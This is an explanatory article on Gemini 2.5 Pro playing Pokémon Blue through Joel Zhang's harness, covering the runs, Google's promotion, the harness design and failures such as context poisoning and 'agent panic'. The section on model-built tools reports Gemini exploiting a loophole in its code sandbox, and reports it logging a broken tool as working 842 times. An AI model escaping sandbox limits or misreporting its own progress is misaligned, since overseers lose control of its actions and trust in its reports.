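# Gemini Plays Pokémon: how Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue

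## The stream, its two completed runs and Google's promotion of them

Gemini Plays Pokémon (GPP) is a livestream on Twitch in which Google's large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro plays *Pokémon Blue*, a 1996 role-playing game for the Nintendo Game Boy. Joel Zhang, a software engineer who does not work for Google, started the stream on 28 March 2025. The model finished the game on 2 May, and in June it completed a second playthrough in half the time. Google's technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the fullest account of both runs.

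Many children have finished Pokémon Blue, but Gemini's run still drew interest, which TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* attributed partly to spectacle and partly to rivalry. In February 2025 Anthropic, a competing AI company, had used the sister game *Pokémon Red* to show off its Claude models, and a Twitch stream called Claude Plays Pokémon was broadcasting Claude's slow progress. Anyone who remembered the game could also judge the model's mistakes without knowing anything about AI, which is not true of most tests that AI companies report.

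### Agents, harnesses and what the game demands

A language model takes in text (and, in Gemini's case, images) and produces text. It becomes an agent when software, called a harness, acts on that output and feeds the results back. The harness also stores the model's memory and gives it tools. In *Google I/O 2025*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2025), described agents as AI models with access to tools, "so they can take actions on your behalf". The context is the text and images that the model receives as input for each output. Zhang's harness sent Gemini a screenshot and RAM data, which are facts about the game read directly from the emulated console's memory. Gemini replied, the harness pressed the buttons, and the cycle repeated. An action is any output that the harness turns into one or more button presses.

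In the game, the player guides a young trainer around a map of towns, routes and caves, catching creatures and sending them into turn-based battles. Each creature has a type that beats some types and loses to others. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) compares this system to rock-paper-scissors. If the whole party faints, the player goes back to the last Pokémon Center visited. To finish, the player must win badges from eight gym leaders, cross a cave called Victory Road, and then beat five opponents in a row: the Elite Four and the Champion.

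Much of the game's difficulty lies between the badges. Trees block some paths until one of the player's Pokémon knows the move Cut. Flash lights dark caves, Surf crosses water and Strength shifts boulders. Each of these moves takes effort to get. According to Google, getting Flash in the first run required the model to catch ten Pokémon, go back to find the character who hands over the move, catch a Pikachu in Viridian Forest, swap it into the party at a computer and teach it the move. The dungeons add other obstacles. The Rocket Hideout has a lift that needs a key, which one particular opponent on the fourth basement floor drops. Silph Co. is an eleven-storey building full of locked doors. The Safari Zone charges an entry fee and allows 500 steps per visit, so a player who runs out of steps has to pay again and start over.

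### The two runs

Claude Plays Pokémon inspired Zhang's stream, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a comparison of the two streams that appeared while Zhang was still adjusting the harness during the first playthrough. On his About page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), he called himself "unaffiliated with Google" and said he chose Blue because Claude was already playing Red and because Blue was the first Pokémon game he had played.

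The first playthrough, run 1, was a development run. According to Google, it was meant to show live how to build a harness that could get a model through the whole game, so Zhang changed the software as difficulties arose. Very late in the run, in Victory Road, the model had solved two of four boulder-pushing puzzles and was making slow progress on the others when Zhang added a helper dedicated to them. The model entered the game's Hall of Fame on 2 May, after 813 hours according to Google. A viewer who kept count reported 816 hours and about 106,500 actions.

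Zhang began a second playthrough on 17 May with a newer version of the model. On 22 May, after Claude Plays Pokémon relaunched with Claude 4 and viewers asked for a simultaneous start, he abandoned that playthrough, wiped Gemini's memory and started run 2 from the opening screen. He promised on the About page to intervene only if a limitation of the system left the model permanently stuck, and said he might wait weeks before deciding that it was. He would then fix the fault and restart from the beginning. Run 2 reached the Hall of Fame in 406.5 hours, just under seventeen days.

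| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2025) | 28 March to 2 May | 22 May to June |
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exp 03-25 | Preview 05-06 |
| Harness | changing throughout | fixed |
| Hours (Google) | 813 | 406.5 |
| Actions (viewer's count) | about 106,500 | 36,801 |
| Seconds per action | about 27 | about 40 |
| Attempts at the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
| Way to Cinnabar Island | Pallet Town and Route 21 | Seafoam Islands |

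### Why the second run took half the time

Run 2 took half as many hours as run 1 but about 65% fewer actions, because each action took longer. Run 1 took 813 hours for 106,500 actions, or about 27 seconds per action, while run 2 took 406.5 hours for 36,801 actions, or about 40 seconds per action. At run 1's pace, run 2 would have taken only about 281 hours. Google's "half the time" figure therefore understates how much more efficient the play became. Google had a decent reason for counting in hours, since a model that deliberates for a long time before each move should not get credit merely for making few moves. It is less clear why each action took longer. The newer model may have reasoned for longer, or Google's servers may have responded more slowly.

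The newer model may well account for some of the improvement, but run 2 also started with a harness that Zhang had needed the whole of run 1 to build. The clearest example is the boulder helper, which was available from the start of run 2 but was added to run 1 only near the end of the game, after the model had spent a long time on the puzzles without it.

The prompt also changed for run 2, telling Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Google thought this had at least partly worked, because Gemini avoided several false beliefs that came from other Pokémon games, but that it might have hurt performance in a few critical places by suppressing correct knowledge. So it isn't clear whether the prompt saved time overall, or how much of run 2's saving came from it.

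Luck and route also affect the comparison. Both runs started with Squirtle, but run 2 went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that Google considered probably the hardest in the game and that run 1 had bypassed. By the viewer's account, run 2 also needed seven tries at the Elite Four and Champion. These extra demands suggest that the underlying gain was larger than the totals show. However, run 2's twelve fewer attempts at the Safari Zone might reflect either skill or a lucky turn at a junction, and one playthrough per setup isn't enough to tell which.

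Separating these causes would require running the March model in the finished harness, or the May model in the unfinished one. Google published one comparison that held the harness fixed, between 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and faster model. It covered the early part of the game, and the choice of model had a strong effect. This is decent evidence that the harness doesn't account for all of Gemini's progress, but it doesn't show how much better the May version of Pro was than the March version.

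### Google's part

Public comparison with Claude began well before the finish. TechCrunch's *Debates over AI benchmarking have reached Pokémon* reported on a viral post on the social network X which claimed that Gemini had overtaken Claude: Gemini had got to Lavender Town while Claude was stuck at Mount Moon, a cave near the start. In April Logan Kilpatrick, product lead for Google AI Studio, the company's site for developers, made a similar comparison. As BusinessGhana reported, he wrote that Gemini had earned its fifth badge and that the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness". Pichai joked in response that Google was working on "API, Artificial Pokémon Intelligence". (API normally stands for application programming interface, the channel through which software such as Zhang's calls a model.)

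Kilpatrick's short caveat was the right one. Pichai's announcement on 2 May had no such caveat: "What a finish! Gemini 2.5 Pro just completed Pokémon Blue!" DeepakNess' *Gemini 2.5 Pro plays Pokemon* includes a longer text of the post, in which Pichai also thanked Zhang "for creating and running the livestream". That credited Zhang for the smaller part of his work. The post did not mention that he had written the software through which the model saw the game, or that he had kept rewriting it while the model played.

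Pichai returned to the subject on 20 May at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. According to PhoneArena, he told the audience that Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed the game and collected all eight badges, and that Google was therefore closer to "Artificial Pokémon Intelligence". The line drew laughter and applause. PhoneArena's account does not mention Zhang or a harness. The edited transcript of Pichai's remarks on Google's blog leaves out the Pokémon passage.

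Google provided the missing context four weeks later, in its technical report of 17 June. GPP is the report's first example of how Gemini can be used, and an appendix spends several more pages on it. Google said that Zhang had modified the harness during run 1, that the model struggled to read the Game Boy screen and relied on a text version of it, and that its reasoning got worse in episodes of apparent "panic". The acknowledgments thank "the Google-independent developer Joel Zhang" for his work and for sharing the design of his setup. The tone is still promotional ("impressive" comes up a lot), but a careful reader can find most of the information needed to discount the boast. Presumably far fewer people read that appendix than saw the post.

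Journalists had meanwhile supplied some of the context. BusinessGhana explained what a harness was and quoted Zhang's request that viewers not treat the stream as a benchmark, because Gemini and Claude "have different tools and receive different information". The Decoder described the text map and the helper instances of Gemini, and summed up the result as "No AGI [artificial general intelligence], but a well-coordinated AI model". TechRadar described "light developer intervention", which seems to understate it, since the whole point of the run was to develop the harness.

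After the technical report came out, PC Gamer concluded that Gemini was not very good at the game, noting that a person can complete the main story in about 26 hours. Run 2 took nearly sixteen times as long, but the ratio is a poor measure of skill because, at 40 seconds per action, much of the time was spent waiting for the model to respond. PC Gamer also attributed the faster second run to "some tweaking by Zhang", but crediting only the tweaks is as mistaken as crediting only the new model.

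### The claim to be first

A year later, *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a stronger claim, that GPP "became the first AI system to complete Pokémon Blue". Zhang is joint first author and another author works at Google DeepMind, so the claim comes from people with a stake in it. Earlier work on Pokémon Red also raises doubts about the claim, because the two games share their map and story and differ mainly in which creatures appear.

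That earlier work used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game repeatedly and a training procedure strengthens behaviour that earns points under rules set by the designers. Pleines and colleagues trained an agent on roughly the first 20% of Red, up to the end of the second gym leader's city. They helped it considerably by starting it after the opening errands with a Squirtle and by awarding points for story events, healing, gaining levels and stepping on new squares of the map. Without the points for new squares, it reached none of the milestones. The best version got past the first gym leader in 98% of attempts and beat the second in 33%. This work does not undermine GPP's claim, but it is not the only precedent.

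But on 5 March 2025, more than three weeks before Zhang's stream began, *Show HN* (2025), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, announced a reinforcement-learning system that "successfully completes the game", meaning Pokémon Red. The network was tiny, with about five million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), according to the project's documentation, *RL Algorithm and Policy*. The documentation lists its inputs as a shrunken image of the screen, a record of the squares already visited, and a long list of facts from the game's memory, including the current map, the items in the bag, the state of the party, the story events completed and the steps left in the Safari Zone.

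One commenter objected that having reward rules for the Team Rocket and Safari Zone sections "smuggles in" outside knowledge of the game. The objection is fair, but it's hard to use in GPP's defence, because Zhang's harness also read the game's memory and he too added help at a place where his player was struggling. If such help disqualifies the Red agent, it also counts against run 1.

So the claim may be literally true of the Blue version, but it is misleading if it means that no AI had beaten this game before. GPP was apparently the first general-purpose language model to finish the game, and this narrower claim holds up much better. Claude, its obvious rival, had not completed Red when BusinessGhana reported Gemini's win. The narrower claim is also more interesting, because the Red agent's training consisted of playing Pokémon Red, whereas Google has reported no such practice for Gemini.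 Gemini came to the game with its general training, including whatever the training text contained about Pokémon, and Zhang's harness.

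## How the harness let the model play

Pokémon Blue ran in mGBA, a program that imitates a Game Boy on a computer, and Zhang's harness was the model's only link to the game.

### One turn of play

At the start of each turn, the harness takes a screenshot from the emulator and draws a grid over it to help the model judge where things are. It adds the player's position, the state of the party and details of the current map, all read from the game's RAM. It sends all of this to Gemini along with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions. By Google's account, the prompt was fairly plain and included the name of the game, Pokémon Blue, the goal of beating it, an explanation of how the harness turned the screen into text, and a few general tips.

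The context also included the explored map, written in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. The harness added a tile only once the player had explored it, and the prompt instructed the model to explore. Using the RAM data, the harness labeled each tile as ground, water, grass, a tree that Cut removes, or a spinner that sends the player sliding. It also marked the doors, ladders and cave mouths that lead to other maps, and counted the visits to each tile, which could show that the model was walking in circles. Viewers saw the map as a picture above the game, but Gemini received it only as text.

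The model then either replied with button presses or called one of two tools, each another instance of Gemini with a narrower prompt. The harness pressed the buttons, waited for the game to update and took the next screenshot. Nothing in this loop chose a destination or a battle move for the model.

### Memory and goals

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness had to include a record of earlier play in each call. It kept recent actions in the context until about 100 had built up, then replaced them with a summary. Every 1,000 turns it compressed the existing summaries again, so by the end of the run the context held the first gym battle only as a summary of earlier summaries. If a turn is one action, run 2's 36,801 actions produced roughly 370 summaries and 36 rounds of compression.

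Zhang said the summaries were meant to reduce the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and AI companies charge for. Summarising may also have helped the model play, since Google observed that it tended to repeat old actions once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

The harness used ordinary software to store each explored map tile exactly and permanently. Gemini's memory for events went through compression, which loses detail and can preserve mistakes, so its memory for places was much more reliable.

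Gemini also kept a written list of one primary, one secondary and one tertiary goal, along with side goals for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team make-up. It could change these goals at any time. An errand such as fetching Flash could continue through many summaries, and the model could return to the list when the actions that had led to the errand were gone from the context.

### Guidance Gemini

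Every 25 turns, the harness ran Guidance Gemini, a second instance of the model that read the same context and criticised the player's decisions. Its job included pointing out hallucinations (confident statements with no basis in the game). It also suggested what to do next, which Zhang called a "walkthrough".

Zhang considered using a strategy guide, but he said on his Gemini Plays Pokémon page that he had ruled it out to keep things fair. He said the walkthrough came entirely from Gemini's training data and was often wrong or incomplete. Guidance Gemini therefore knew nothing about Pokémon that the model playing the game didn't, but it could add information to the context, true or false, that that model would not have brought up by itself.

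The walkthrough is hard to reconcile with run 2's instruction to play as a newcomer. Zhang's page still described it in June, while run 2 was under way. Unless he gave the critic the same instruction, this second instance of Gemini was supplying knowledge of the game every 25 turns to a model that had been told not to use it.

### The pathfinder and the boulder puzzle strategist

Zhang added the pathfinder on 14 April, when Gemini was stuck in a maze of spinner tiles on the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout. For the pathfinder, Zhang prompted Gemini to simulate a route-finding algorithm in its reasoning and then check the route against the map. Google said the prompt left the choice of algorithm open. Zhang gave the example of breadth-first search, which lists every tile one step from the player's tile, then every tile two steps away, and so on until it reaches the destination.

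A few lines of ordinary code can find a route instantly and without error. The pathfinder ran no code, so Gemini had to search for a route in writing, keeping track of walls and the tiles it had already covered. It often did so over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. It found routes of up to 50 actions, and 150 in an extreme case, and it could solve the Rocket Hideout maze on the first attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper model, could not find routes that long and often missed simpler ones. This difference is good evidence that the route-finding ability came from the model, because a pathfinder written in code would have worked the same with either.

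A commenter under *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* said the tool could plan a route to a tile halfway across a map, but not into unexplored tiles. If so, it was most useful for crossing areas the player had already explored.

The boulder puzzle strategist worked similarly. Its prompt described how boulders move, what counted as a solution and how to check one, and Gemini then simulated sequences of pushes. Zhang acknowledged that Gemini could occasionally succeed without the tool, as it had on two of the Victory Road puzzles. With the tool, Gemini solved some of the complex puzzles on the first attempt. Gemini also used it in run 2 in the Seafoam Islands, where the boulders have to fall through holes across several floors.

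Google reported that Gemini had written most of both prompts, but this isn't enough to credit the model with the tools, because writing a prompt on request is the easier part. Zhang watched the stream, worked out why the player was stuck, and decided that a separate call with a narrower task would fix it. A reply under the same article made the same point about the whole harness, saying that Gemini wrote much of it on instruction but didn't design or test it.

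### Playing without images

During one portion of the game, Zhang removed every image from the context, and the model played about as well as before. Google concluded that most of its performance did not depend much on visual input. Breunig (2025), in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, noted that this was unexpected, since sending screenshots to a model that can read images seems the obvious thing to do. That the screenshots mattered little was discovered only because Gemini was bad at reading the Game Boy's pixels.

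The result implies that Gemini got most of its information about the screen from the RAM data rather than the pictures. A human player has to recognise that a patch of pixels is a tree or a staircase, but Gemini received that fact as a label with coordinates. It still had to decide what to do about the tree, and such decisions are most of the game. Gemini would probably have played badly with pictures and no text. Google called the translation into text "necessary", and *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* described informal trials in which models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had trouble getting out of the first room without a refined harness.

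Google gave no figures for the test and did not identify the portion of the game, so images may have mattered more elsewhere.

### Whether the help was cheating

Some viewers thought Zhang's changes during run 1 amounted to cheating, and they had some evidence. In the Rocket Hideout, Zhang told Gemini to talk to a particular opponent twice to get the Lift Key, because of a bug that *Pokémon Yellow* later fixed. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that he also limited the model's use of escape items, which take the player out of a dungeon. He edited the prompt to discourage routes across several floors after noticing that they led to hallucinations. One observer said the prompt eventually became detailed enough to advise using Surf on long journeys across water.

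Some of these interventions matter more than others. Any player learns to surf across water, and the Lift Key hint worked around a fault in the game. The limit on escape items seems more significant because it removed a bad option that the model kept choosing. The two tools probably made the most difference, and Zhang built each in response to a specific obstacle.

Zhang replied that his changes had improved Gemini's general decision-making and reasoning, and that he had never given specific hints except for the Lift Key. He added that Claude's harness had been refined in a similar way before its stream began, so the main difference was that his audience could watch. Of the explored map, he said, "That's subjective, but I personally don't consider it cheating." He argued that people build mental maps as they play and that current models could not.

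The claim about hints is slightly too strong. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reported that he had also directly told Gemini to stay on the third basement floor and solve the maze there. That was a specific hint, though it can't have helped much, because Gemini refused and left the floor. The rest of his defence is reasonable if he was aiming to develop a harness in public, as he said he was. It is a weaker defence of the headline that Gemini had completed the game.

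The model finished run 2 without live help, which settles part of the dispute. But Zhang had developed the harness on the same game, with the same mazes and boulders, so the run couldn't show how the model would do on a game he had not prepared the harness for. Outsiders also couldn't inspect the full prompt at the time, though Karten and colleagues have since included the GPP harness in the public code for their paper.

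### Tools that the model built

GPP's later playthroughs came closer to that missing test. The system beat the Elite Four in *Pokémon Yellow Legacy*, a fan-made revision of Yellow, on hard mode in August 2025, and finished *Pokémon Crystal*, a 2000 sequel, in November. For these games, Zhang replaced the hand-written specialists with general tools that let the model make its own: a command for defining a new helper instance, a way to write and run code, and a notepad.

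Karten and colleagues describe several things Gemini did with its tools unprompted. It used a loophole in the code sandbox to create a general command for sending sequences of button presses. For a switch puzzle in Pokémon Crystal, it wrote a table of the possible switch settings. In Yellow Legacy, it kept rewriting its battle adviser as it repeatedly lost to the Elite Four. The adviser grew, shrank and grew again, and ended as a main one that passed questions to smaller ones. Gemini reached the Champion four times and won on the fourth.

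The tools Gemini wrote for itself also created new kinds of failure. In August 2025 the model wanted to use the move Fly to reach the Power Plant and kept overshooting in the menus, so it wrote a tool to navigate them. To run such a tool, it had to enter "tool" in the field for button presses. It entered "Down" instead, so the harness ignored the tool and pressed Down. Gemini recorded that its tool was working and sent the same output 842 times. Throughout the episode, which lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, it wrote self-assessments that included a promise to watch for confirmation bias. The model concluded that the Power Plant was not on the list only after the cursor had gone through every city and returned to its starting point.

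In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang described racing the two models inside the GPP harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half the turns and with about 60% fewer tokens, according to Karten and colleagues. In a lighthouse full of pits, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of safer ideas, stepped into a pit and found the way forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck there in a loop of bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to win the Fog Badge. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reported that the older model had four badges when the newer one finished with all sixteen. Both models started with the same harness, but each built its own tools, so part of the newer model's lead may have come from building better ones.

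### Automating the human's part

Even then, people revised the system prompt and the built-in functions after watching the stream. *Continual Harness*, the May 2026 paper by Karten, Zhang and colleagues, gives this job to a model too. It divides a harness into four editable parts: the system prompt, the helper instances, a library of skills (reusable routines, many of them code) and a memory of facts.

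At regular intervals, a program called the Refiner, which runs on the same model as the player, reads the recent record of play. It looks for problems such as walking in loops, failed tool calls, stalled objectives and missed chances to explore. It then revises each part of the harness in a separate pass, rewriting the prompt, adding or deleting helpers, repairing broken code and updating the memory. The game continues from the same point. Earlier methods for improving prompts had to finish an attempt and start over between revisions, which makes them poorly suited to a game that takes weeks.

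The experiments used *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald* (2004), with at least three attempts per setup. They covered play up to the third gym at most. In the minimal condition, the model had the screen, a text map of the nearby area, the buttons and a generic prompt. The expert condition used hand-built harnesses with helpers, route-finding code, a type chart, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. The self-refined condition began with the minimal harness and had the Refiner revise it. Some further attempts started with parts built in an earlier attempt, which were either frozen or still open to revision.

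Measured in button presses, self-refinement recovered most of the gap between the minimal and expert harnesses. The rest of the gap lay mainly in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in long battles. On Emerald, results depended heavily on the size of the model:

| Gemini 3 model | Minimal harness: milestones reached, cost | Self-refined harness: milestones reached, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98%, $215 | 100%, $130 (from scratch) |
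| Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 (inherited, still updating) |
| Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 13% or less, similar or higher cost |

The Refiner cut the cost by about 40% for Pro. Its benefit for Flash was small and erratic, and it made things worse for Flash-Lite. A model apparently has to be fairly good before it can improve its own harness.

The 98% result may be more relevant to GPP. Gemini 3 Pro got nearly all the way through the tested part of Emerald with no stored memory, helpers or map of where it had been. Three gyms are much less than a whole game, but the result suggests that much of Zhang's 2025 harness made up for weaknesses that newer models have largely lost. But every condition included the text map, so these experiments don't show whether the models had learned to read the screen.

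Karten and colleagues give two accounts of how an inherited harness performed on Red, and as stated they can't both be right. In the main text, the inherited harness, which continued to update, beat the one built from scratch at every milestone. In the appendix, it fell behind the from-scratch harness, and eventually below even the minimal one, after the model dropped its inherited helpers in favour of new, untested ones. The appendix also reports that the models never used most of the skills they wrote.

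In July 2026 Karten and colleagues tested Continual Harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with hidden rules, where knowledge of Pokémon doesn't help. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it scored 20.54% for $774, while the same model in another self-improving harness, Hermes, scored 8.25% for $5,674. Hermes completed more levels (70 to 64), but it used about 15 times as many actions as a human on the levels it completed, while Continual Harness used 1.5 times as many on its own. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions.

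Other developers have taken up the idea. *Prime Agent* (2026) builds Continual Harness into a general-purpose agent and keeps a version history so it can undo bad revisions. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) covers such systems as a group and gives the rule that a capable coding model can diagnose and patch its own harness, while a small or specialised model needs a separate one to do it. This fits what happened to Flash-Lite.

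## Where the model's reasoning held and where it failed, including the "panic"

Gemini did best on problems that rewarded persistence. In the Safari Zone, it had to cross four maps within the step limit and collect both Surf and Strength, which took 17 attempts in run 1 and 5 in run 2. A player who failed too often could run out of money for the entry fee and get stuck permanently. In another playthrough, Gemini started with the Fire-type Charmander and lost to Misty, the Water-type gym leader. It then spent over 24 hours raising a Pikachu and a Bellsprout by about 25 levels in total, and won the rematch.

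Google's most interesting example comes from Cycling Road, a slope on which the player slides south unless something is in the way. Two of its tiles are open only to the north, and leaving them takes faster button presses than the harness's built-in delays allowed. Gemini landed on one of them and tried walking, the Escape Rope item and the move Dig, none of which worked. After four hours it tried Fly, which carries the player to any town already visited, and got out.

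Google argued that this solution can't have come from the training data, because the trap can't occur in the ordinary game. But what Fly does is common knowledge among players, so the training data could have included it. Gemini applied that knowledge to a situation nobody had written about. The four hours amount to several hundred actions at either run's pace, so the episode is decent evidence of flexible reasoning but not of quick reasoning.

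### Knowledge from the wrong game

At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. By Google's account, Gemini several times acted as though it needed the Tea, and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over. The training text presumably describes both versions of the scene in similar words, and Gemini recalled the wrong one. Exploring was a poor way to correct the mistake, because failing to find an item is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

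Run 2's instruction to play as a newcomer was meant to prevent errors like the Tea and to test more cleanly whether the model could reason its way through the game. But in the scene with the guard, an instruction that suppresses the Tea may also suppress the vending machine, which is the right answer. A model also can't forget on request, and knowledge it leaves out of its stated reasoning can still affect which building it tries first. Run 2 was therefore at best a somewhat cleaner test of the model's reasoning.

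In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much newer models know about these games. They wrote 100 short questions per game about facts needed to make progress in two official games, Red and Crystal, and two fan-made games, Brown and Prism. The fan-made games run on the same engines but have new regions and stories and much less documentation. The researchers asked each question separately, without web search, and graded the answers by hand.

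| Correct answers | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 60% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Crystal (official) | 61% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Brown (fan-made) | 8% | 13% | 8% | 29% |
| Prism (fan-made) | 16% | 15% | 16% | 29% |

They also found that GPT-5 knew about the thirsty guards and the vending machine before playing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't tested, but it would be surprising if it knew little about Blue, given that the much smaller Gemma 4 31B got 60% on Red.

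Ashok and colleagues then had an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash play the games without access to the console's memory. On the first frame of Red, it set a goal of triggering the scene with Professor Oak by trying to walk out of town. Within 100 rounds it had chosen its first Pokémon, beaten its rival and reached the next city. It then got stuck trying to choose a first Pokémon again. In Brown it wandered around the houses of the starting town, fell into a loop and never got a Pokémon.

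The researchers attributed the difference to memorised knowledge, which probably explains most of it. But Brown's professor is in the neighbouring town, while Red's is in the player's own town. An agent that expected the usual pattern would search the wrong town, so some of the failure in Brown may be another case of the Tea problem, where knowledge of one game misleads the model in another.

### Context poisoning

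A false belief does more damage once the model writes it down. Gemini's goals and summaries stayed in the context, so it kept rereading its mistakes as facts, and each summary could pass them on to the next. Google called this context poisoning and said it could take a very long time to undo. Google named Guidance Gemini, which read the same false beliefs, as one of the causes of such fixations.

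In one of Google's examples, Gemini proposes entering and leaving a house in the hope that a guard will have moved. Trying this once is harmless, but with the idea stored in several places, Gemini could keep returning to it however often it failed.

Context poisoning also led to what Google called the "black-out" strategy. Gemini would deliberately let its whole party faint so that the game sent it back to a Pokémon Center, at the cost of half its money, when it could have walked out. The strategy made some sense given Gemini's belief that there was no other exit, but that belief was false.

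### Long histories and short views

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens of context, but it tended to repeat old actions once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens. Google called this anecdotal and suggested that finding a fact in a long text is a different skill from reasoning over that text.

Google's benchmark results fit this suggestion. On LOFT, a retrieval test, the model scored 87.0% with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and 69.8% at one million. On MRCR-V2, which Google classes as a reasoning test, its score fell from 58.0% to 16.4% over the same range. The model probably repeated itself because language models continue patterns, and a long record of play contains hundreds of examples of the same button presses.

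Gemini also struggled with what Google called "topological traps", where a goal looked close but required a detour. On the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout, the right staircase is visible to the south, but the player can reach it only by going the long way around. Route 13 has a single correct path, along a narrow pass at the top. On the third floor of Victory Road, the player must push a boulder from the upper right to a switch in the upper left, ignoring the ladders, exits and other boulders to the south.

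When Gemini chose its moves a few at a time, only steps towards the staircase looked like progress, even though the route required a detour. The pathfinder avoided this problem in the Rocket Hideout maze because it had to write out a complete route before the player moved. So the model could do the reasoning as long as the harness made it plan the whole route at once and the context wasn't too long.

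### Seven tries at the Elite Four

The mistakes at the end of run 2 are harder to excuse, because Gemini apparently had the knowledge it needed. According to the viewer who counted the run's actions, Gemini's team had a smaller level advantage over the Elite Four and Champion than its team in run 1. After losing, Gemini spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight back to the Elite Four.

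It also used the Full Heal as though it restored health. The item only cures conditions such as poison. Its name misleads people too, but the viewer said that Gemini gave the correct effect when asked directly. In one attempt, Gemini had the Champion down to a single Pokémon but lost because it didn't use the items in its bag to revive its only strong team member, even though it had used the same items earlier. The newcomer prompt may have contributed to the Full Heal mistake, which a real newcomer could easily make, but it doesn't explain forgetting to revive a Pokémon.

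### Agent panic

The best-known failure began when the party was low on health or on power points, which limit how often a Pokémon can use each move. Gemini then wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it had to heal the party immediately or escape from the dungeon, often with Dig or an Escape Rope. Google called this "agent panic" and said that it appeared to coincide with visibly worse reasoning. In the one concrete example Google gave, Gemini stopped using the pathfinder entirely for stretches of play.

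The example is well chosen because a reasonable change of priorities can't explain the model's failure to use the pathfinder. Healing a weak party and leaving a cave where every few steps may bring another battle are both sensible goals, and a player pursuing them needs a short route out, which the pathfinder could provide. Zhang's limit on escape items at least removed one bad way of trying to leave.

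Google also cites the audience as evidence, saying that panic occurred in enough separate instances for people in the Twitch chat to notice it as it happened. This is some evidence, because outsiders could recognise the pattern live. But the viewers could read one another's comments, and once panic had become a running theme, they would have looked for it whenever the party was in trouble. They also had little reason to remember the times when Gemini's party was low on health and it walked out without panicking.

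Google's description doesn't include a count of the episodes or figures for how often Gemini called the pathfinder during them and at other times. Google also didn't compare them with stretches in which the party was equally weak but the text stayed calm. Bad play could easily have caused the panic, rather than the reverse. A model that is lost in a cave gets into more battles, its party weakens, and its text becomes urgent. A long, difficult dungeon could also produce both the urgent text and the poor reasoning without either causing the other.

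Google wrote carefully that certain situations caused the model to "simulate" panic, and it put "panic" in quotation marks. Press coverage of Gemini's later self-criticism in users' conversations was much looser. Gadget Review's *When Your AI Rage-Quits* described a bug that "felt uncomfortably human", and Futurism wrote that Google's AI "keeps melting down in despondent self-loathing". These phrases suggest that the model suffers. "Simulate" avoids that claim, but it isn't quite neutral, because it can suggest a performance with nothing behind it. Google had no evidence for that, since it reported no examination of the model's internal activity during the "panic" episodes.

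### What might be going on

At least three explanations fit Google's description.

The panic might be imitation. The training text contains many passages by people in trouble who write this way, and Gemini may be continuing in their style. If it is only imitation, Gemini would play just as badly without the panicked words when its Pokémon are at the same low health, and telling it to write calmly would change its text but not how it plays.

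The "panic" might be a loop in which each statement that the party must heal makes another more likely, within one long stretch of reasoning or through the goals and summaries that the harness saves. Talk of healing would then crowd out everything else, including use of the pathfinder. If so, the problem should get worse as the repetitions build up and stop when someone deletes them, even if the party is still weak. An unemotional phrase repeated equally often should do similar harm.

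Or the model might have an internal state, a pattern of activity in its network that represents something like danger or desperation and changes what the model does. If so, researchers should be able to detect the pattern before the urgent words appear, and strengthening or weakening it should change how the model plays even when the text looks calm.

None of the research discussed here tested these predictions on Gemini playing Pokémon, but two studies from 2026 come fairly close. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) gave nine models tasks, many of them impossible number puzzles, and rejected their answers over several turns. The study collected 4,000 responses per model, and another model rated each one for frustration from 0 to 10. In the eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of the largest Gemma model's responses scored 5 or higher. Gemini models also showed raised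 levels of frustration, while every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families had less than 1% of its responses score that high.

Soligo and colleagues' test of whether models recover from distress is the most relevant to the loop explanation. They cut off very distressed responses shortly before the end, paraphrased them and had models continue the text. No model consistently recovered. They had also trained a version of Gemma to prefer calm answers, using 280 pairs of examples. This cut its share of high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3% in the ordinary tests, but when it had to continue distressed text, 38% of its responses still scored 5 or higher. So distressed text in the context can keep distress going even in a model that rarely produces it unprompted.

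Gadget Review reported that Logan Kilpatrick of Google gave a similar explanation for Gemini's self-criticism in users' conversations, calling the behavior "an annoying infinite looping bug". The frustration scores measure only wording, so they can't show whether the models also made worse decisions. Soligo and colleagues say their evidence can't separate internal states from roleplay or learned patterns of text.

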